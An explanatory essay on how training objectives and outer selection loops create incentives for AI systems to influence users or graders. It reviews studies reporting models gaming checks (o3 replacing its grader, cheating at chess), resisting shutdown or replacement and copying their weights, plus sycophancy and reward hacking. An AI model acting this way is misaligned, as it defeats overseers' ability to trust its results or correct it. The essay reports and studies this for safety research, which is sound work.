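Population-based training also produced cooperation when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because learners tend to repeat their actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward.

For example, suppose five learners are cooperating in separate copies of the game, and after each step the worst becomes a copy of the best. One starts to defect and earns 0.5, so another learner becomes a copy of it. Two steps later, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, so copying begins to turn the defectors back into cooperators.

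Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point. From other starting points, it always learned to defect.

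The Q-learning result shows that a correct diagram of one step can still mislead. As in the decoupled approval experiments, the learner's estimate for an action depended partly on the circumstances in which it usually took that action.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. With context swapping, a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner takes over its copy of the environment, and that learner may be a rival in the next comparison.

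This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training and kept Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run. The exception was a population of 10 learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in the simulated recommender system, which the experiments on path-specific objectives later reused. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically collapsing to a single type after a few hundred steps.

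Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it caused less change, so a test on weak models could have missed the problem.

With population-based training, context swapping had no significant effect on how quickly or how far users changed. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the environment became different over time, so a recommender moved to a new copy could face users who needed different recommendations.

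In the simulation, recommendations change users by design, so the results don't measure how strongly real users react. The pattern also held only when the user types started out about equally common and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. Still, the experiment shows that selection can increase such changes even if the inner training ignores them.

### Choosing settings by live results

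Companies commonly compare versions of a system in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. If the company keeps the version whose users return most often, its choice creates the path

version → users' habits → return visits → version kept

even if the training of each version ignored return visits.

Some companies have automated part of this loop. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to propose new settings for ranking content. In each round, the system compares the latest A/B results with its forecasts and corrects the forecasts, then chooses a target for the next settings. The settings play the same role as the learning rates in population-based training, although the system has far fewer versions to compare.

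*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) evaluates recommendations on Pinterest, an image-sharing service, partly by counting daily, weekly and monthly active users. The designers want to reward long-term effects, but a monthly count doesn't distinguish users who find the service useful from users who have developed a habit they regret.

A company can also introduce the path before any live test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) chooses which candidate versions of a chatbot to test on real users by using a model that predicts whether users will return within six hours. The paper says that this target is not user welfare and that the prediction should never decide a launch. But a candidate that helps users without bringing them back may never reach a live test. The prediction can also include the effects of earlier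 influence on users, as the click model trained on the old recommender's logs can.

#### Changing what users ask

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can do better in a live experiment by changing which requests users send. The chatbot might suggest easy follow-up tasks, or respond in ways that discourage them from attempting difficult ones.

Suppose two chatbots both satisfy users on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If half of all requests are hard, each chatbot satisfies users on 70% of requests overall. If one chatbot's suggestions reduce its share of hard requests to a quarter, its average rises to 80%, although it is no better at either kind of request.

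Developers could adapt context swapping by moving users between versions every day, so that no version benefits for long from its effects on them. But *When Both Sides Adapt* also explains why daily swapping could hide improvements. Users who have learned that a chatbot is bad at hard tasks stop asking it to do them, and they may need time with a better version before they start again.

### People who choose between versions

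The outer loop can also be a meeting where managers decide what to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April 2025, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good A/B results persuaded OpenAI to launch it. The AI newsletter Interconnects reports that these tests measured engagement time and thumbs-up ratings, among other things. The training also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, so A/B selection probably did not make the model sycophantic, though it did help a sycophantic version pass the final check. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term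 feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A longer test would detect when users tire of flattery, but it would also reward a version for making users dependent on it. Users' attachment to a model can affect how long it survives. Fortune (2026) reports that devoted users once kept OpenAI from removing GPT-4o. When OpenAI again announced plans to retire it, in January 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

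Choosing between a few versions is much weaker than training, however. If one version in 1,000 has learned to make users dependent, a company that compares ten versions has about a 1% chance that any of the ten does this. Krueger and colleagues similarly saw more failures when populations were larger and comparisons more frequent. The risk grows when training already pushes versions in the harmful direction, or when the company builds each new version from the last winner.

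Giving up live comparisons could also leave faults in the inner objective undetected. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots that developers improved by combining human feedback, reward models and A/B tests of engagement. The twelfth version got worse because training exploited the reward model where its scores were unreliable. A company that selected only by those scores might have kept that version.

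### Preference data from deployed models

Developers also train new versions on the reactions of people who use the current one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to predict when users would leave a "Love" reaction and used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight on this reward raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28% but produced visible reward hacking.

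If the chatbot changes what its users like, those changes will appear in the next round of data. Each response still gets credit only for the reaction to it, so the training doesn't reward the chatbot for changing people's tastes. The tastes may drift anyway, like the failure rate in the retrained bankruptcy forecast.

The incentive appears if developers add a step that rewards the change. They might train several chatbots, each on its own users' reactions, and keep the one with the most enthusiastic users, or apply a rating from the end of a long conversation to every message in it. Both procedures reward early messages for influencing how the user reacts later.

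A loop can also form without any further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs change the world and so affect their own later outputs. For example, an agent that writes social media posts might see which posts got the most replies and make the next ones more provocative. A diagram with one node for each post and no arrows between posts would leave out this loop.

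### Supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs

In expert iteration, a model produces many outputs, developers keep the successful ones, and they fine-tune the model to reproduce them. In best-of-n training, they keep only the best of n outputs for each task. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, so its diagram seems to offer the same assurance as the diagram for training on fixed labels.

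But the labels are no longer independent of the system's answers. Each one is the model's own answer, kept because of its result.

Suppose the recommender initially shows inflaming posts 10% of the time. The developers keep every post a user clicks on, then train the recommender to reproduce the mixture of posts they kept. Real users click on 80% of inflaming posts and 50% of plain ones, so each round multiplies the ratio of inflaming to plain posts by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. If the developers instead filter by the frozen model's predictions for calm users, which are 40% for inflaming posts and 50% for plain ones, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

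| Rounds of filtering and fine-tuning | Inflaming posts, filtered by real clicks | Inflaming posts, filtered by predicted clicks of calm users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 54% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 92% | 1.2% |

The supervised loss is the same in both columns. The difference comes from the filter, which in the first column creates the path

recommender → posts → opinion → clicks → training examples → next recommender

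Best-of-n can work faster. If the recommender proposes four posts and the developers keep the one with the highest click rate in a large test, the share of inflaming posts rises from 10% to 34% after one round, 81% after two, and 99.9% after three.

A short calculation shows why this resembles reinforcement learning. Let R be 1 if the developers keep an output and 0 if they discard it, and let π(a) be the probability that the model produces output a. At the start of fine-tuning, the average update from the kept outputs is proportional to

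E[R ∇ log π(a)] = Σ R(a) ∇π(a) = ∇ E[R]

where R(a) is the probability that the developers keep output a. The supervised update therefore initially points in the direction that most increases the chance of passing the filter. It is the same direction as a policy gradient update with R as the reward.

Whether fine-tuning on filtered outputs creates a harmful incentive depends on the filter. Filtering with an automatic proof checker doesn't reward influence over people. If an overseer approves outputs before anyone acts on them, the analysis of approval-based objectives applies. But if developers keep conversations that were followed by a purchase, fine-tuning rewards whatever helped make the sale, including pressure and false claims.

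Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its post-training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses. Knowing that this step is supervised is not enough to determine what it rewards, because that also depends on who or what produced the responses and how the developers decided they were ideal.

### Variables that hide a path

An analyst who includes the outer loop can still miss a path by choosing the wrong variables. Everitt and colleagues explain that modellers have some freedom to merge or split variables. Their basic diagram of reinforcement learning has a single node for the state at each step, but a more detailed one separates the reward function from the rest of the state.

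The test flags the single state node in the basic diagram. The designers want the agent to change the state, so this would not worry them, and they might not notice that the agent could also raise its score by changing the reward function. Merging two variables never makes the test miss a path entirely, because a path through either variable becomes a path through the merged one. But merging can put a harmful path and an intended one in the same node.

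Leaving a variable out can be worse. Suppose an analyst draws a coding assistant's program, the test script that grades it and the resulting score, but leaves out the computer that runs them both. If the diagram has no arrow from the program to the test script, the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive on the script. But the program may be able to edit files on that computer, including the script. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it replaced the program that graded its answers.

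Leaving out the overseer causes a similar problem. Suppose a manager rates an assistant's proposals. If the diagram connects each proposal directly to its rating, it shows no path by which January's proposals could affect how the manager rates June's.

Some omissions are harmless if the modeller reconnects the remaining variables. For example, an intermediate variable can be replaced with an arrow from its cause to its effect, although the test then can't be applied to the missing variable. Everitt and colleagues warn against removing a common cause. In a system that learns its reward from human feedback, the person's preferences affect every piece of feedback. Without a node for those preferences, the diagram wrongly implies that one piece of feedback reveals nothing about the others.

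Under their rule, a diagram should have a directed path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could change the second. For each missing path, an analyst can ask whether changing the first variable could in fact change the second. This check is most useful when different teams control the two variables, such as the chatbot's messages and the company's choice of its next model.

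### Causal structure that changes

Causal influence diagrams have a fixed set of arrows, but a system's connections to the world can change. A chatbot that only answers questions might persuade its user to give it access to an email account. It could then email people it couldn't reach before.

An analyst can handle this example by drawing every arrow that might exist and using the functions to switch each one on or off. The test would remain sound, but it would flag more variables, including many that the chatbot can rarely affect. The approach fails if A causes B in some circumstances and B causes A in others, because drawing both arrows would create a cycle. Carey suggests that a probability tree, which gives each sequence of events its own branch, may describe such cases better.

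Carey also warns about other decision-makers who respond to a system's policy. Suppose a shop uses a program to set its prices, and a rival studies the program before choosing its own strategy. The program can then affect the rival through what the rival expects it to do, even if the rival sees none of its prices before choosing. A diagram that treats the rival as an ordinary part of the environment may lack this path, so the single-agent test could wrongly rule out an incentive. Lewis Hammond and co-authors have extended the diagrams to several agents, but in 2024 Carey left a full analysis of incentives in that setting to future work.

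### What developers know from their own designs

Everitt and colleagues, who developed the framework, acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that analysts must know the causal relationships and that the diagrams struggle to represent relationships that change. They reply that causal models in general require such knowledge, and that in this setting much of it follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective.

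The reply is strongest for arrows into the score. Developers choose the loss, the discount factor and the data, so they can check whether a user's opinion enters the calculation. They know much less about what the system can influence. It is therefore usually safer to argue that a variable cannot affect the score than to argue that the system cannot affect the variable.

The reply also applies to outer loops, since companies design their A/B tests, filters and release decisions too. But the people who wrote the training objective may not know how the company chooses its models. An analyst who reads only the training code would find the frozen click model but miss the monthly comparison of real clicks.

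## From the objective to the trained model

If an analyst has found every causal path, including the one through the monthly comparison of real clicks, and the score still doesn't depend on users' opinions, then the objective gives the recommender no incentive to control those opinions. But users interact with the trained model, which can do things its objective never rewarded.

It is easy to confuse three claims about such a recommender:

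1. The objective gives no incentive to control opinions. The score would be the same if users' opinions were different.
2. Training supplies no gradient towards controlling opinions. No update makes a post more likely because of what the post does to opinions.
3. The trained model will not try to control opinions, even with users and posts unlike those in training.

The graphical test shows only whether the objective rewards controlling the environment. Training updates can teach a model to steer more or less than the objective rewards. On-policy distillation usually drops the part of the update that would teach a student model to steer towards easy text, although the divergence over whole texts rewards such steering. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner sometimes learned to cooperate, although its objective counted only the present step. The finished model's behaviour is even harder to infer.

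### Two policies that training cannot tell apart

An objective that is indifferent between two policies can produce either of them. Suppose calm users click on plain and inflaming posts equally often, so the frozen model predicts 0.5 for both. Let p be the probability that the recommender shows an inflaming post. If a single parameter controls p, the average policy gradient update to that parameter is proportional to

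p(1 − p)(0.5 − 0.5) = 0

Training pushes the recommender neither towards inflaming posts nor away from them, so the result depends on the starting point. If p starts at 0.7, only random drift will change it, and the recommender will agitate about 70% of its users. For a language model, the starting point is usually a network that has already learned to imitate human writing, including the writing of people who want power.

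Two policies can also behave identically on all the training data and differently elsewhere. Suppose one policy picks whichever post calm users are more likely to click, and another picks whichever post agitates more users. Only the first two posts in the table are available during training, and the other two appear after release.

| Post | Clicks predicted for calm users | Users it agitates |
|---|---|---|
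| Match report | 0.6 | 10% |
| Recipe | 0.5 | 0% |
| Plain post | 0.5 | 0% |
| Inflaming post | 0.4 | 100% |

During training, both policies choose the match report and score 0.6, so no update can favour one over the other. After release, the first policy shows the plain post and the second shows the inflammatory one. The second policy aims to agitate, although the score never depended on anyone's opinion.

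One training example with the plain and inflaming posts would have distinguished the two policies, because the agitating policy would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.5. But developers can't train a model on every situation that will arise once it is widely used.

### The intentional stance

Everitt and colleagues defend the step from objective to trained model with Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system can be treated as optimising its training reward if doing so predicts its behaviour well. They think present systems already meet this condition and expect more advanced ones to meet it more easily.

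The prediction is reasonable when training has covered many situations and the new ones are similar. It fails for the agitating policy above, whose behaviour after release is easier to predict if we treat it as wanting to agitate people. The intentional stance lets us attribute whichever goal best predicts behaviour, which may not be the training objective.

Everitt and colleagues also list cases where the stance works badly. It is of little use for explaining the mistakes of a system with limited reasoning ability, or how a system responds to inputs designed to fool it. It also fits poorly when a system starts out behaving like an agent and then changes or damages itself.

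### Learned optimisers

A model may also have a goal in a more literal sense. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no such search, so it isn't an optimiser, although the person who searched for a good design was one. Whether a neural network is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

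If training produces a network that does run such a search, there are two objectives. The training process uses the base objective to choose between networks, and the network uses the mesa-objective to choose between its own outputs. Developers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever worked well enough during training.

In one example, developers reward a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The system therefore earns the same reward whether it aims for the door or for something red. If it later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may find the doors, or it may skilfully navigate to the red objects. Evolution is a looser analogy. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people often pursue other aims and may decide not to have children.

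An objective diagram describes the base objective. Once training has finished, the network's outputs no longer depend on that objective, so the network's own plans may include a path that is missing from the diagram. Hubinger and colleagues were especially concerned about a network that understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own objective. Such a network might do well on a harmless base objective during training because doing well helps it keep its own.

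None of this shows that harmless objectives usually produce such networks. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood.

### Why a model may ignore an incentive

The difference between the training objective and the trained model also weakens predictions of bad behaviour. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens some ways of acting in some situations, and that a trained agent need not care about reward itself.

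Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever they see it put rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the rewards strengthen its habits of finding and collecting rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, an optimal policy might seize it, but this robot has no history of acting for the sake of reward. If it cares about tidying up, it may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave the rubbish.

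Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy usually assume that the agent tries everything. Turner points out that such an agent would have to try addictive drugs, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The recommender scored on real clicks shows how much exploration matters. With click rates of 0.8 for inflaming posts and 0.5 for plain ones, the average update towards inflaming posts is proportional to

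p(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.5)

This is 0.075 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0003 at p = 0.001. At p = 0 it is zero, and the recommender never discovers the strategy that its objective rewards most.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or, if the goal is the only red object, reaching red objects. One commenter on the post agreed that the resulting policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but noted that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward.

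Turner later limited the argument to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. In the original post, he also said that starting from a pretrained language model would affect the argument in ways he had not yet analysed. An agent that is indifferent to reward may still want to control the reward button. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner helped shape the post, remarked that an AI system would probably want this control to stop others from changing its values.

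The graphical test is still useful on this account, because it identifies effects that cannot explain why an action scored higher. If the diagram has no path from a user's opinion to the score, agitating the user is never the reason training reinforces the choice of a post. Training can still reinforce agitation by accident, as it did when the agitating posts were also popular.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four environments with built-in flaws, including one that allows reward tampering and one in which models evaluate themselves. Language models trained in these environments with reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the flaws for higher reward without being told to. This supports the prediction that models act on incentives they can discover, but it doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake.

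### Testing whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a way to tell whether a system is aiming at something. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

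Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the chances for left and right swap. Once it has learned this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, while a mechanical toy that always turns right will keep turning right.

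A further experiment tests whether the mouse's position is an end or only a means. The experimenter makes the chance of getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get the cheese.

The same test separates the two versions of the recommender in which calm users click on inflaming posts 55% of the time. We reverse the effects of the posts, so that plain posts agitate users and inflaming posts leave them calm, and then retrain. The recommender scored on real clicks originally showed inflaming posts, which scored 0.8 against 0.5 for plain posts. After retraining, it shows plain posts, which score 0.6 against 0.55 for inflaming posts. The recommender scored by the frozen model keeps showing inflaming posts because the frozen model's predictions haven't changed, so although it agitated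 users before the reversal, it wasn't adapting its behaviour to do so.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that made it. A thermostat will not adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count a reinforcement learning system as an agent when its training process is included, but not the frozen policy that training produces. A language model is harder to classify, because a user can describe a change to it in the prompt and it may adapt without retraining.

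Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, their procedure recovers the correct diagram, including which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Agents must respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, and must not switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. An experimenter can do this in a small simulation, but not for a recommender's effect on its users' opinions.

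### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify the intentional stance. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The goal is worth +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation goes as follows:

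1. Model a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes. It moves towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.
2. Choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here this is ln 2, which gives 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
3. Find the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the mouse does: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
4. Subtract the same quantity for a random guess, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

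The result is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure shows how far the behaviour is from chance, not whether the mouse succeeds.

A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions are linked to a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. In such cases the score can't distinguish an instrumental goal from a final one, so observers can find evidence of goals before the distant outcome occurs.

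However, the measure can give a side effect as high a score as a goal. The frozen-model recommender that always shows inflaming posts gets the maximum score of 0.69 for agitating users, because the hypothesis that its goal is to agitate people predicts its choices perfectly. The adaptation test avoids this error because it changes the effects of the posts.

The measure also depends on which variables are chosen. Any policy that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so the measure is not very informative for a language model if the only variable is the text it writes. It covers only the situations that the system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only on small grid environments, and it may take too much computation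 for large systems.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran something close to an adaptation test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believed about its grading, rather than the grading itself, and observed whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

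They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions. If the first does so 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points.

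The researchers applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late stages. It stayed comparatively small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

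They checked the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on their rewards. For one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument, because reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to what it thought a grader wanted. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, to include a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other aim.

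### Comparing stages of training

If reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards control of the environment, models might show more instrumental behaviour after this training than before. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examined this with a new benchmark, InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks check whether a model's answers include reasoning about goals such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

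Models from different developers differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead ran the benchmark on successive versions of a single open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Another model, GPT-4o, judged each response.

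| Stage | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

On 13 of the 76 tasks, the supervised version gave an instrumental response and the final version did not, while on 3 tasks only the final version gave one. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental responses fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final version.

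The final drop fits what a causal influence diagram would suggest. Alparslan and colleagues note that a reward for a correct mathematical answer gives little direct reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown. But the diagram doesn't explain why the rate rose before it fell. Much of the rise came during preference training, before reinforcement learning began.

The measurements are also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Some prompts nearly invite the behaviour, such as one that asks a conference-planning system to describe steps that people "may not immediately notice". Alparslan and colleagues found that simple differences in prompt framing didn't account for the decline. But they cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so changes in how long the model reasoned before answering could have affected what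 the judge saw. The benchmark measures what the model writes, so the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing any underlying goal.

#### The effect of thinking before answering

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistency in models' decisions instead of asking them about their motives. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a model decides whether a slightly better system should replace an existing one. It decides once as the existing system and once as the replacement, with the same performance figures. The self-preservation rate is how often the model favours keeping the existing system when it plays that system and installing the replacement when it plays the replacement.

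Qwen3-30B-Instruct did this 76.6% of the time. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which shares the same base model but learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did it 33.2% of the time. Much of this difference could come from the second model reasoning at length before it answers, rather than from reinforcement learning reducing the bias. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, switching off reasoning raised the rate from 41.6% to 85.6% with no further training. Similarly, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at its highest.

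Results for the other models are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a rate of 49.4%, compared with 39.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. Across the 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A high rate may also partly reflect a model's readiness to argue for whichever role the prompt gives it.

Tests of models' actions give different results from tests of their written answers. *Instrumental Choices* examined 1,680 runs by ten models working as agents in a computer terminal, and judged each run mainly by what the model had changed there. Instrumental behaviour was rare. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%, so differences between averages can depend heavily on the choice of models and tasks.

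### Instrumental behaviour after supervised training

Pretraining does not reward a language model for its effects on later text, although the model may still imitate people who seek power. According to *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, reinforcement learning on long tasks is likely to weaken this protection, especially when it makes up a larger share of training and requires general problem-solving.

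But purely supervised fine-tuning has also produced models that resist shutdown. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and other models on 1,073 short dialogues. In each, a user set a task and explained how they would score it, and the assistant gave a poor answer that exploited the scoring method, such as a text filled with the phrases the user was counting. The researchers filtered out dialogues containing lies or dangerous advice.

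The trained GPT-4.1 then tried to cheat in 94% of chess games, a much more complicated setting than the training dialogues. It was also more likely to resist when told it faced shutdown, and it sometimes tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that define the network. The training labels were fixed, so the model could not affect its score by changing its environment, and no training example showed a system protecting itself.

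This broader misbehaviour appeared after training on the full range of tasks, even when the researchers diluted them heavily with ordinary dialogues, but not after training on the coding tasks alone. Taylor and colleagues caution that their tasks were simpler than those on which models cheat in practice.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which researchers deliberately trained a model to argue for its own continued operation. Each training example contained only one exchange, but the behaviour carried over to conversations of up to eight turns in 36 new scenarios. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model included a recommendation to keep itself available, citing its experience with the system. It didn't refuse the task or deceive anyone. The behaviour is less surprising here than in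 GPT-4.1 because the model was trained to imitate it.

Reinforcement learning can produce similarly broad changes from narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models became misaligned on unrelated questions after a grader rewarded them for incorrect answers in a narrow area. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training. The researchers suggest that the starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers.
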